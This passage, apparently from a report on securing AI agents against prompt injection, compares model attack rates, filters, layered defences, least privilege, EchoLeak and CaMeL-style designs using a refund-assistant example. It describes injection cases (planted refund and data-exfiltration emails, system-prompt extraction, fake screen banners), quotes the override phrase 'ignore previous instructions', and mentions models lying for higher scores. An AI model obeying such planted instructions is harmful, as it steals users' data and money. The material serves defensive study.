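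So an average rate describes few real applications well. The kettle shop's assistant might resemble one of the 13 safe scenarios or the one that failed, and the retailer can't tell which from the average.

### How much the rate depends on the test

Anthropic's other tests used attackers who could adapt to the model's responses, because a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones. The table compares four Anthropic models, all with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

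| Model | IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Web browsing, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 was nearly the best at resisting prompt injection on the IPI benchmark but nearly the worst in the web browsing test, while Sonnet 5 was last on the benchmark and by far the best in the browsing test. A retailer that relied only on the IPI benchmark to choose a model for a web-browsing assistant would pick the wrong one. Thinking before acting lowered Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 17.44% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% in the browsing test. None of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's browser product when its detectors and a check on outgoing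 actions were switched on.

Researchers elsewhere have measured much higher attack success rates. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.4 against an automated attacker, whose injections succeeded 38.7% of the time on average before the researchers added their own defence. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they disclose different tests, so readers can't directly compare the companies' own figures.

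Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer results from a common set of tests. iAfrica reports that Google's models did best: attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind, while the rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither article gives an injection figure for Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A provider's good result this year may therefore not last, even if the model stays the same.

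### From a benchmark to a million attempts

At 0.2% per attempt, a million attempts against Opus 5 would produce about 2,000 successes. At Sol's 3.1%, they would produce about 31,000. But an attempt here means an attack that reaches the model, and most emails are not attacks. For a deployer, the expected loss is roughly

*N* × *a* × *p* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of outside texts the agent processes, *a* the share that carry an attack, *p* the chance that an attack succeeds, and *c* the average cost of a success. If the kettle shop's assistant processes a million emails a year and one in 10,000 contains an injection, it faces 100 attempts. At 0.2%, one would succeed about every five years.

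The benchmark rate may overestimate or underestimate *p*. The 1,130 attacks were selected for their strength, and an ordinary criminal may write weaker ones. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the application, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But none of the 1,130 attacks was designed for the kettle shop, and someone who studied its assistant for a month might write more effective ones.

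Real attacks also come in batches. Anthropic notes that one planted instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, wrote that because a model's weights stay fixed between versions, an attack that works will keep working until they change. The 2,000 successes in a million might be one effective attack that 2,000 shops received in the same week.

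The provider can lower *p* for every customer at once. A retailer that moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 got a model with a benchmark attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% instead of 5.5%, without writing any code. The provider has much less influence over *c*, which depends mostly on what the deployer has connected to the model. If the shop's payment software caps each refund at £50 and each successful attack yields only one refund, 2,000 successes cost at most £100,000 in refunds. If the assistant can export the whole customer database, a single success may do more damage than that.

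One of OpenAI's trials shows how a deployer can limit the losses from a successful attack. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack Andon Labs' vending machine, which was run by an AI agent. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to order a new $100 item and sell it for $0.50, cut the price of another expensive item to $0.50, and cancel a different customer's order. The machine allowed no price below $0.50. If the minimum had been close to what each item cost, Andon Labs would have lost very little on the sales, even if the agent had been just as easy to fool about prices.

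## Filters added by the deployer and what several layers achieve together

A price floor or a refund cap limits the money lost to a successful injection. The deployer can also try to reduce the number of successful injections by adding filters. An input filter checks or edits text, such as an email from the support mailbox, before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply or tool call. The retailer can add both without the provider's help because all this text passes through the retailer's own software.

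### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a list of fixed rules, usually text patterns. A rule might block any email that contains "ignore previous instructions". Rules run almost instantly and always give the same result for the same input, but an attacker can look for wording they don't cover. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that blocked a request for its "system prompt" but partly answered one for its "prompt instructions".

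A trained classifier, such as Protect AI's 2024 detector, learns from examples of attacks and ordinary text, so it can catch wording that nobody wrote a rule for. DataSentinel instead uses a model trained to be unusually easy to hijack, and instructs it to repeat a code while it processes the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the code, the text probably contains an injection.

The retailer can also use a second language model as a judge. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an ordinary commercial model to say whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected passage. Software then deletes that passage from the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and passes on the rest. The assistant can still deal with the cracked lid, which it could not do if the filter blocked the whole email. The judge's accuracy depends heavily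 on its instructions. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the injections. Adding a definition cut its misses to 16% but raised false positives from 0.06% to 11%.

DataFilter, the small model from Wang and colleagues, rewrites the text to delete planted instructions. It receives the user's request along with the data, because some commands in the data are legitimate. A test email headed "TODOs for the week", for example, consists largely of commands. A version trained without the user's request stopped every attack in one benchmark by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, useful or not. Early versions also made up an ending for the passage after deleting an injection, so the researchers added training examples that break off abruptly.

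Both removal methods look mainly for instructions, so either might well leave in a false claim that a manager has approved a refund.

### False positives, delay and money

Shi and colleagues tested several filters with a GPT-4.1 agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with prompt injections planted in the data.

| Filter | Harmless texts flagged | Injections missed | Attacks that succeeded |
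|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If these rates held for a mailbox that receives a million harmless emails a year, Protect AI's classifier would flag about 284,000 of them and PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 about 5,600. Since few emails contain attacks, most flagged emails would be harmless even with the better filter.

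The rates may not carry over, because they differed between two tests on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that, with no attack present, DataSentinel cut the share of tasks an agent completed from 81.4% to 36.6%. They attributed the drop to a high false-positive rate, but Shi and colleagues had measured that rate at 0.1%. The two groups used different models for the agent and may have set the detector up differently. A retailer would have to measure false positives on its own mail.

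In the same test, DataFilter lowered task completion only to 79.4%. Wang and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.6 seconds and less than $0.0005 to each task. The delay makes a task 4% longer for an agent on GPT-5.1, which was already slow, and 17.5% longer for one on GPT-4o. They calculated these figures from published prices and server speeds instead of timing a live system. Using a large model as the judge would normally cost more, since the retailer pays for a second large model to process every incoming text. Smaller judges are cheaper but can be too inaccurate to be useful. Shi and colleagues tried one with 0.6 billion weights, which flagged 63% of harmless texts. When they let it reason first, it missed 76% of the injections instead.

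These two groups compared their own tools with rivals, but they work at universities and describe their tests in detail. Many other claims about filters come from companies that sell them. Help Net Security's *F5 targets AI runtime risk with new guardrails and adversarial testing tools* (2026) relays F5's promise of "consistent protection" against injections and jailbreaks, and its claim that it adds over 10,000 attack techniques to its testing database every month. A buyer cannot tell from the size of that database how many attacks get past the filter. Cyril's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (2026), which compares Red Hat's guardrails with another approach, was published on Red Hat's own website.

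### Checking replies for a known secret

Deep and colleagues' study, published in April 2026, also involves a commercial interest. Six of its seven authors list Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, as their affiliation, and the seventh is at the University of Michigan. The paper recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences.

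The researchers put three secrets into a chatbot's system prompt: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second model then tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round. It kept the five most successful prompts, rewrote them and tried again, for up to 500 rounds. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. A chatbot with no defence revealed its whole system prompt within ten rounds.

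| Defence | Round in which a severe leak occurred |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge model on incoming text | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated ranking of instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Check on the reply in application code | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

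Here a severe leak is a reply that scores at least 0.9 out of 1, which it does by containing all three secrets. The last two configurations had no leaks of any size. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks in their repeated tests of these two, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

The perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could hardly have produced any other result. The output filter blocked replies that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program counted a leak only when it found such pieces. A reply that spelled the token backwards would have passed the filter and scored zero. The attacking model kept whichever prompts scored highest, so the selection did not favour prompts that drew out encoded or paraphrased text. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded text can evade both their filter and their scoring.

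The study still shows why this kind of check is useful. The program compares each reply with the same three strings, however cleverly a user persuades the model. It needs no judgement, takes milliseconds and will almost never block an innocent reply, though keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether is safer still. A filter for harmful meaning can't rely on such a list, because people can express the same idea in endless ways and the harm may depend on facts outside the text. The kettle shop can easily check that no reply contains its staff discount code, but it would need to know about the order to tell whether "we will refund you in full" is a mistake.

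### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, found that published defences generally became much weaker when attackers adapted to them. Filters tested this way since then have had very mixed results, depending on how hard the attacker tried.

Wang and colleagues first wrote their own attacks on DataFilter. In one, they greeted the filter by name and asked it to return the injection as clean data. At most 1% of these attacks worked. They then used a much stronger method. They gave a leading model plenty of time to reason and information about the defences it faced, and had it rewrite the attack repeatedly. This method succeeded every time against an undefended agent, 93% of the time against PromptArmor and 83% of the time against DataFilter. Some successful injections were presented as a necessary step in the user's own task.

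PromptArmor's developers had reported that only 0.34% of attacks succeeded in their adaptive test. Their attacker produced templates by automated trial and error, and these worked only 37% of the time even without a filter. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild PromptArmor and changed its prompt slightly, but that change is very unlikely to explain a rise from 0.34% to 93%. The strength of the attacker probably accounts for most of the rise.

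Wang and colleagues call their stronger attack an unrealistic worst case because it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system. A stranger who emails the kettle shop normally doesn't find out how its filter handled the message. However, DataFilter is free to download, so an attacker who guesses that the shop uses it can test attacks on their own copy.

Test length also matters. In Deep and colleagues' first 25 rounds, the defence that put security rules before and after the other instructions leaked only fragments, with a worst score of 0.05. By round 277, its worst score was 0.95. Most of the defences that failed scored near zero for a long period and then failed suddenly, so a short test would not have revealed the weakness.

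### The arithmetic of layers

Every filter misses something, so the usual advice is to use several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 paper about relying on many safety techniques at once, illustrates the appeal with an example in which five techniques each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

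The share of attacks that get past two filters is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first let through, and 1% of attacks pass both. If the filters tend to miss the same attacks, the second might miss half of what the first let through, and 5% pass both. That is still half as many as with the first filter alone, but five times as many as if the misses were independent.

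The general formula uses the correlation *ρ* between the two filters' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If the filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that passes both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two filters each miss 10%, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*, the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.44 gives the 5% in the example.

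In safety engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one problem disables several protections at about the same time. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flood and suggest using the idea to assess AI guardrails. For filters, the common cause might be an attack in a language that none of their training data covered, or an attacker who searches for wording that gets past every filter.

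A filter built on the same model as the agent may be especially prone to this. Both were trained on the same text, so they may share weaknesses, and the same injection may work on both. In Deep and colleagues' study, the judge that screened incoming text was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model it was protecting, and this defence was the first to suffer a severe leak despite having fixed rules in front of it. PromptArmor's results suggest otherwise, at least for ordinary attacks. Detecting an injection is a different task from carrying out a request that contains one, and GPT-4.1 missed only 0.1% of the injections as a judge, even though more than half of the attacks succeeded against it as an agent.

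### How often real filters miss the same cases

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap directly. It tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four language model judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. Of these actions, 560 were dangerous enough that a filter should block them.

Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, almost exactly the pessimistic case in the example above. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%. Combined with one of those judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

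Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would miss the same share. Two filters that each miss 10% and together miss 5% are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers.

| Combination | Worth in independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Three judges from the same company | 1.5 |
| Four judges | 1.7 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.9 to 2.1 |

Judges from different companies overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same one, and adding a judge built on a DeepSeek model did not change this. Buying the filter from another provider may therefore not help much, and a shared model family can explain only part of the overlap. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap comes from this difficulty range from 32% to 62%, and he concludes that his data cannot settle the question.

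A filter's score on its own is also a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that got past any group of three judges. Nearly all of its new catches were cases that every judge had also caught.

Sometimes a filter refers an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. OpenAI's judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a person stopped all 47 and 9.8% if nobody stopped any. The table above counts referrals as misses, which is also the right count for a deployer that has nobody checking them at night.

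There are two reasons for caution about the good result for rules and a judge. First, Yang's actions came from a fixed collection, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Second, some of the test cases had helped the rules' developers find missing rules, and the rules missed 53% on a separate set about cloud services and other subjects they had not been written for. A rented judge can also change. Yang asked for one version of Anthropic's Opus and received an older one for 50 of 112 batches. He noticed only because he had recorded the version used for each call.

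### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested layered safeguards against an attacker who adapts. They attacked seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, first separately and then in several combinations. For the jailbreak, they placed sentences from a fixed pool before a harmful request, kept the sentence combinations that worked best and varied them over 30 generations.

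Only one safeguard, a separate guard model with eight billion parameters, made much difference. It cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Against a second type of attack, which had a thirtieth of the search budget, it let 19% through. Four of the other safeguards blocked at most 30 of 800 attack prompts, too few for a measure of their diversity to mean much.

The researchers then tested four pairs without the guard model, and none did better than its stronger member alone. A stack of all six safeguards without the guard model let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six. Estimates based on attacking each safeguard separately had put the stack's rate at only 47%, which made it look safer than it was.

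The six safeguards also tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but this was not clear evidence of a shared flaw. When the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No two safeguards' failures were measurably more correlated than that. Some requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was used. Current models and filters are much stronger than those tested, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison would be worth repeating on newer systems.

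More layers also mean more false positives, because a harmless request has to pass all of them. Two filters that each block a different 1% of harmless requests block 2% between them. In their test, Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but the assembled stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate measurements.

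For the kettle shop, a second judge model would therefore probably add less protection than its own test score suggests, while still costing money and blocking some honest customers. A check that works differently, such as the refund cap in the payment software, is a better second layer.

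## Limiting what a deployed system can do and where its data can go

A refund cap in the payment software still applies when a stranger's email has completely fooled the model. Controls like this are designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and they limit what those attacks can do. OWASP, an open community of security practitioners that publishes lists of common software risks, now makes such controls its main recommendation.

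On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders advise readers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

| Risk | Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 |
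|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 8 | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |

Practitioners' votes decided earlier editions of OWASP's ranking. In this edition, votes counted for 75% and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents for the other 25%. Both supported a higher rank for excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs. Prompt injection stayed first even though the incident databases contain few cases of it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block injections that few succeed. That may be right, but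 the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims didn't notice them.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarises a person's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. A malicious email causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a plug-in that only reads mail, connecting the plug-in through a read-only login, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

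The kettle shop can apply the same principle to its assistant's tools. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends simple tools that each do one thing. A tool that returns a single order is much safer than one that runs any database command, because a fooled model can do only what its tools allow.

The login each tool uses also affects what data the model can reach. If the order lookup uses a shop-wide account, the model can retrieve anyone's order by supplying a different number. If it uses the login of the customer in the chat, the database returns only that customer's orders, which solves the confused deputy problem for that tool.

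The shop can also check the arguments of a tool call, which are the values the model fills in. Better still, it can remove arguments the model doesn't need to choose. For example, a refund tool could accept only an order number, and the payment software would then take the price from the order record and refund the original card.

Isolation limits the damage when a tool itself goes wrong. For example, the program that opens customers' photographs could run on a separate machine with no access to the internet or the order database. A malicious file that exploited the program would then expose little data, and the attacker would have no way to send that data out.

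OWASP also advises developers to have the systems that hold the data or money authorize actions, instead of leaving that to the model. The 2026 list applies this to system prompts and other hidden instructions. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that developers should not rely on these instructions alone to control who may do what.

### An injected email, with and without the controls

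Suppose the shop, in a hurry, gave its assistant a single account that can read and change every order, refund any amount to any card, and email any address. The customer with the cracked lid asks for her £38 back. The assistant searches the mailbox for cracked kettles and finds her email along with one from a stranger. The stranger's email contains instructions to refund £400 on a different order and to send recent customers' addresses to an outside mailbox.

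If the injection works, the model generates two extra tool calls, and the shop's software carries them out because both are in the right format. The customer receives her £38 and notices nothing.

A more careful version of the assistant would stop the attack in several places:

| Control | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| The mailbox search returns only emails from the customer's own address | The model does not receive the stranger's email |
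| The order and refund tools use the customer's login | Neither tool works on the other order |
| The payment software sets the amount and pays the original card | The attacker cannot choose how much to take or where to send it |
| Refunds above £50 wait for a member of staff | The £400 refund does not go out automatically |
| The assistant has no general email tool | It cannot email the addresses to anyone |

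The first control could fail, because a stranger can forge a sender's address if the mail system does not verify it. The other four would still work, and none of them depends on detecting an injection.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits on the authority that one agent passes to another. It tests them by assuming that the attacker already controls the model's next tool call and measuring whether the limits block it, so the test does not rely on the model falling for an attack. A retailer could test its own assistant similarly by sending forbidden calls straight to its software. The limits reduced the agent's usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in interactive runs.

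Now suppose the customer is lying and her kettle is fine. The order is hers, it is twelve days old, and the refund is £38. Every control in the table permits the payment, because the shop built the assistant to make payments like this one.

Some lies are easier to catch than others. If she says a manager has approved the refund, the payment software can look for the approval in the staff system instead of relying on her email. But no database records whether a lid is cracked. The shop can ask her to return the kettle, or it can accept some false claims as a cost of business, as it would with human clerks. A limit on each customer's total refunds would at least stop her from making the same claim every week.

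### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An agent is at risk of leaking data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that tell the agent to find the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any of the three elements blocks this kind of theft, even if the model is easy to fool.

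Stolen data can leave a system by routes that are hard to spot. An agent without an email tool may still be able to open web addresses, and an address can contain stolen data. The attack on Claude Code that hid secret keys in a computer's name worked this way. A chat window that loads images automatically can also leak data, because it requests each image from the server in the image's address.

The trifecta covers stolen data, so it would not flag an agent that can only be tricked into paying refunds. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is broader. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

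- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The refund assistant has all three. Disconnecting the mailbox would not fix this, because the shop can't fully trust what customers type in the chat either. The assistant also needs order records to handle refunds. The shop could have it prepare refunds for staff to approve instead of paying them itself, which would satisfy the rule but lose much of the labour saving.

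The rule is a rough guide. It puts an agent that issues £5 vouchers in the same category as one that makes bank transfers. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. For instance, if an agent without access to private data reads outside messages and posts on the shop's public page, a stranger might get it to publish an insult.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. An attacker outside the company could send an employee an email with planted instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential files. Its reply could cause the employee's software to send some of that information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email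 or click on anything.

Two boundaries failed. The first should have kept a stranger's email from influencing what Copilot did with confidential files, but the email and the files went into the same model input. The second should have stopped Copilot's reply from triggering a request to an outside server. Microsoft had protections at both points, including a classifier for injected instructions and restrictions on links, but the researchers bypassed them.

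OpenAI, which supplied models for Copilot, could have made them harder to fool, but only Microsoft controlled how its software displayed replies. Microsoft, the deployer in the terms used here, fixed the flaw in this deployment control on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no affected customers. The companies using Copilot could not fix the flaw themselves, but they could reduce the possible loss by limiting which files Copilot could search.

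### Treating output as untrusted

EchoLeak relied partly on software that acted on the model's reply without checking it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a family of attacks that use a model to reach old weaknesses in databases, web pages and other programs. The weakness is usually in the other program, which treats the model's output as safe even though an attacker has influenced it.

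In one documented case, a chatbot translated plain-language requests into database commands and ran them through an account with access to every table. An outsider could get the full list of users by asking for it. Telling the model to refuse dangerous commands was not enough, because a prompt injection could override the instruction. Restricting the account to the few records the chatbot needed would have prevented the leak.

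In another case, DeepSeek's chat page ran part of the model's reply as code. An attacker could use this to run a script in a user's browser and read the token that kept the user logged in. The usual remedy is to convert special characters before display, so that the browser shows any code as plain text. Web developers have long done this with comments from strangers and need to do the same with a model's replies.

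Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application whose agent could be tricked into making requests from the company's server, and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. Some models were much more susceptible than others, so switching to a more resistant one would make attacks less likely to succeed. The application would still have the weakness.

Output handling fell from fifth to tenth on OWASP's list. Advait Patel, who created the security tool DockSec, told the security company ReversingLabs that it fell because the other risks had become more urgent, and that output handling was still not safe. He noted that the category now includes software that fetches links automatically, the kind of weakness EchoLeak exploited.

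### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Least privilege works well for a narrow assistant but is harder to apply to a general office agent, which may need access to someone's mail, files and calendar in the same afternoon. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps the access but prevents untrusted text from determining how the agent uses that access. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

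Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. Applied to the kettle shop, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model receives the customer's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that looks up her order, finds her email, determines which part is broken, and issues a refund if the shop's policy covers that part. It has not seen the email.
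2. An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the email as a value without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a fixed form, such as "broken part: lid".
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. If it calculates a new value from others, their labels carry over, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.
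5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

If the email contains an instruction to send customer addresses to a stranger, the instruction may affect the quarantined model's output. But that model cannot call a tool, and the program has no step that sends addresses anywhere, so the attacker can at most change the value in the form.

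The labels protect against attacks on those values. If the program sends an invoice to an address found in an email, an attacker might replace the address with his own without changing any of the steps. The label records that the address came from an email, so the interpreter can enforce a policy against sending private data there.

The property behind this, stated mathematically in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), is that changing untrusted data cannot alter any value the system labels as trusted. This guarantee is much firmer than a filter's because it does not depend on a model recognising the attack.

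### What CaMeL still lets through

The email can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program issues a refund when the lid is cracked, a false report of a cracked lid leads to a refund. CaMeL ensures that the agent follows the plan, but it can't check whether the information it receives is true.

CaMeL also treats the user as trusted. This suits an employee using an office assistant, but the kettle shop's customer may be the attacker, and the privileged model bases its plan on what she writes. Even with CaMeL, the shop would need to run order lookups under the customer's own login and keep its fixed limits on refunds.

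Agents that work together create another gap, even when each one is protected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent retrieved the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent kept the text separate from its own plan, but put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

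Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a test adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The standard attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap between agents. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so these figures measure only how well it protects the plan.

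*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to a harder case, agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan may include dismissing a cookie banner, but a model still has to look at the screen to find the button. An attacker who draws a fake banner can redirect the click without adding a step to the plan. The paper's strictest check, which compares the judgements of two models, missed one such attack even with a high rate of false alarms.

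### What the protection costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Two later comparisons confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness.

When Du and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 62.5% without a defence. But the share of tasks the agent completed without attacks fell from 86.0% to 42.5%, with a margin of error of about ten points. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw's own design completed 59. Both teams were promoting a rival system and had to adapt CaMeL to their own test software, which may have reduced its performance.

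Part of the loss is built into the design. The privileged model must write its program before seeing the data, so it cannot plan for a request such as "please do what I asked in my email". On AgentDyn, a benchmark with many open-ended tasks of this kind, Du and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 68.3%.

Another part of the loss depends on how well the privileged model writes programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their version tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so a retailer using a current model might lose less than these tests suggest.

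CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026). For computer-use agents, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that CaMeL adds 1.88 times the tokens an undefended agent uses. Fides, a similar design that tracks labels on data, adds 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens because it reruns the planner with the full history at every step.

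### Newer designs

Later systems try to keep the agent flexible. Progent has a model write a policy from the user's request, checks every tool call against it, and updates the policy as the task proceeds. DRIFT also adjusts its rules during the task. SecureClaw lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, as an ordinary agent does. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a design for coding agents that fixes the agent's permissions from a trusted policy before the agent reads any outside text.

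RATION, which Du and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a running total, because an agent can do damage through a series of steps that are each permitted, such as restarting a service so often that nobody can use it. The kettle shop has the same problem if its £50 cap applies to each refund and a fooled assistant issues a hundred of them.

RATION takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient of an email or a maximum total payment. It also uses records of similar past tasks to identify the expected tools and set thresholds for the number of calls, changes and tokens. It normally sets each threshold so that 95% of the past tasks would have stayed within it. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that break an explicit limit or use an unexpected tool. If the agent only exceeds a threshold, the software prompts it to reconsider.

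The table gives some of Du and colleagues' results. They used GPT-4.1 for AgentDojo and GPT-5.4 for DTap, a newer benchmark in which an automated attacker writes the injections.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | DTap: attacks that succeeded | DTap: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 86.0% | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 42.5% | 28.4% | 68.7% |
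| Tool Filter (removes tools the task seems not to need) | 3.4% | 34.5% | 11.2% | 29.0% |
| Progent | 7.1% | 80.9% | 31.1% | 77.1% |
| DRIFT | 9.2% | 73.1% | 29.2% | 67.5% |
| RATION | 0.0% | 83.6% | 16.5% | 80.4% |

CaMeL's poor result on DTap shows that a guarantee about plans and labels does not ensure a low rate of successful attacks. CaMeL will permit an attacker's goal if the plan already allows it or nobody has written a policy against it. DTap covers 14 fields of work, each of which would need its own policies.

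RATION has the best balance in the table, but there are reasons for caution. All its developers list Perplexity, a company that sells AI products, as an affiliation. They built its expectations from other tasks in the same benchmarks, which probably resemble the test tasks more closely than a new shop's records would resemble its future business. RATION also raises a threshold by half each time the agent exceeds it, so after three warnings the limit is more than three times the original.

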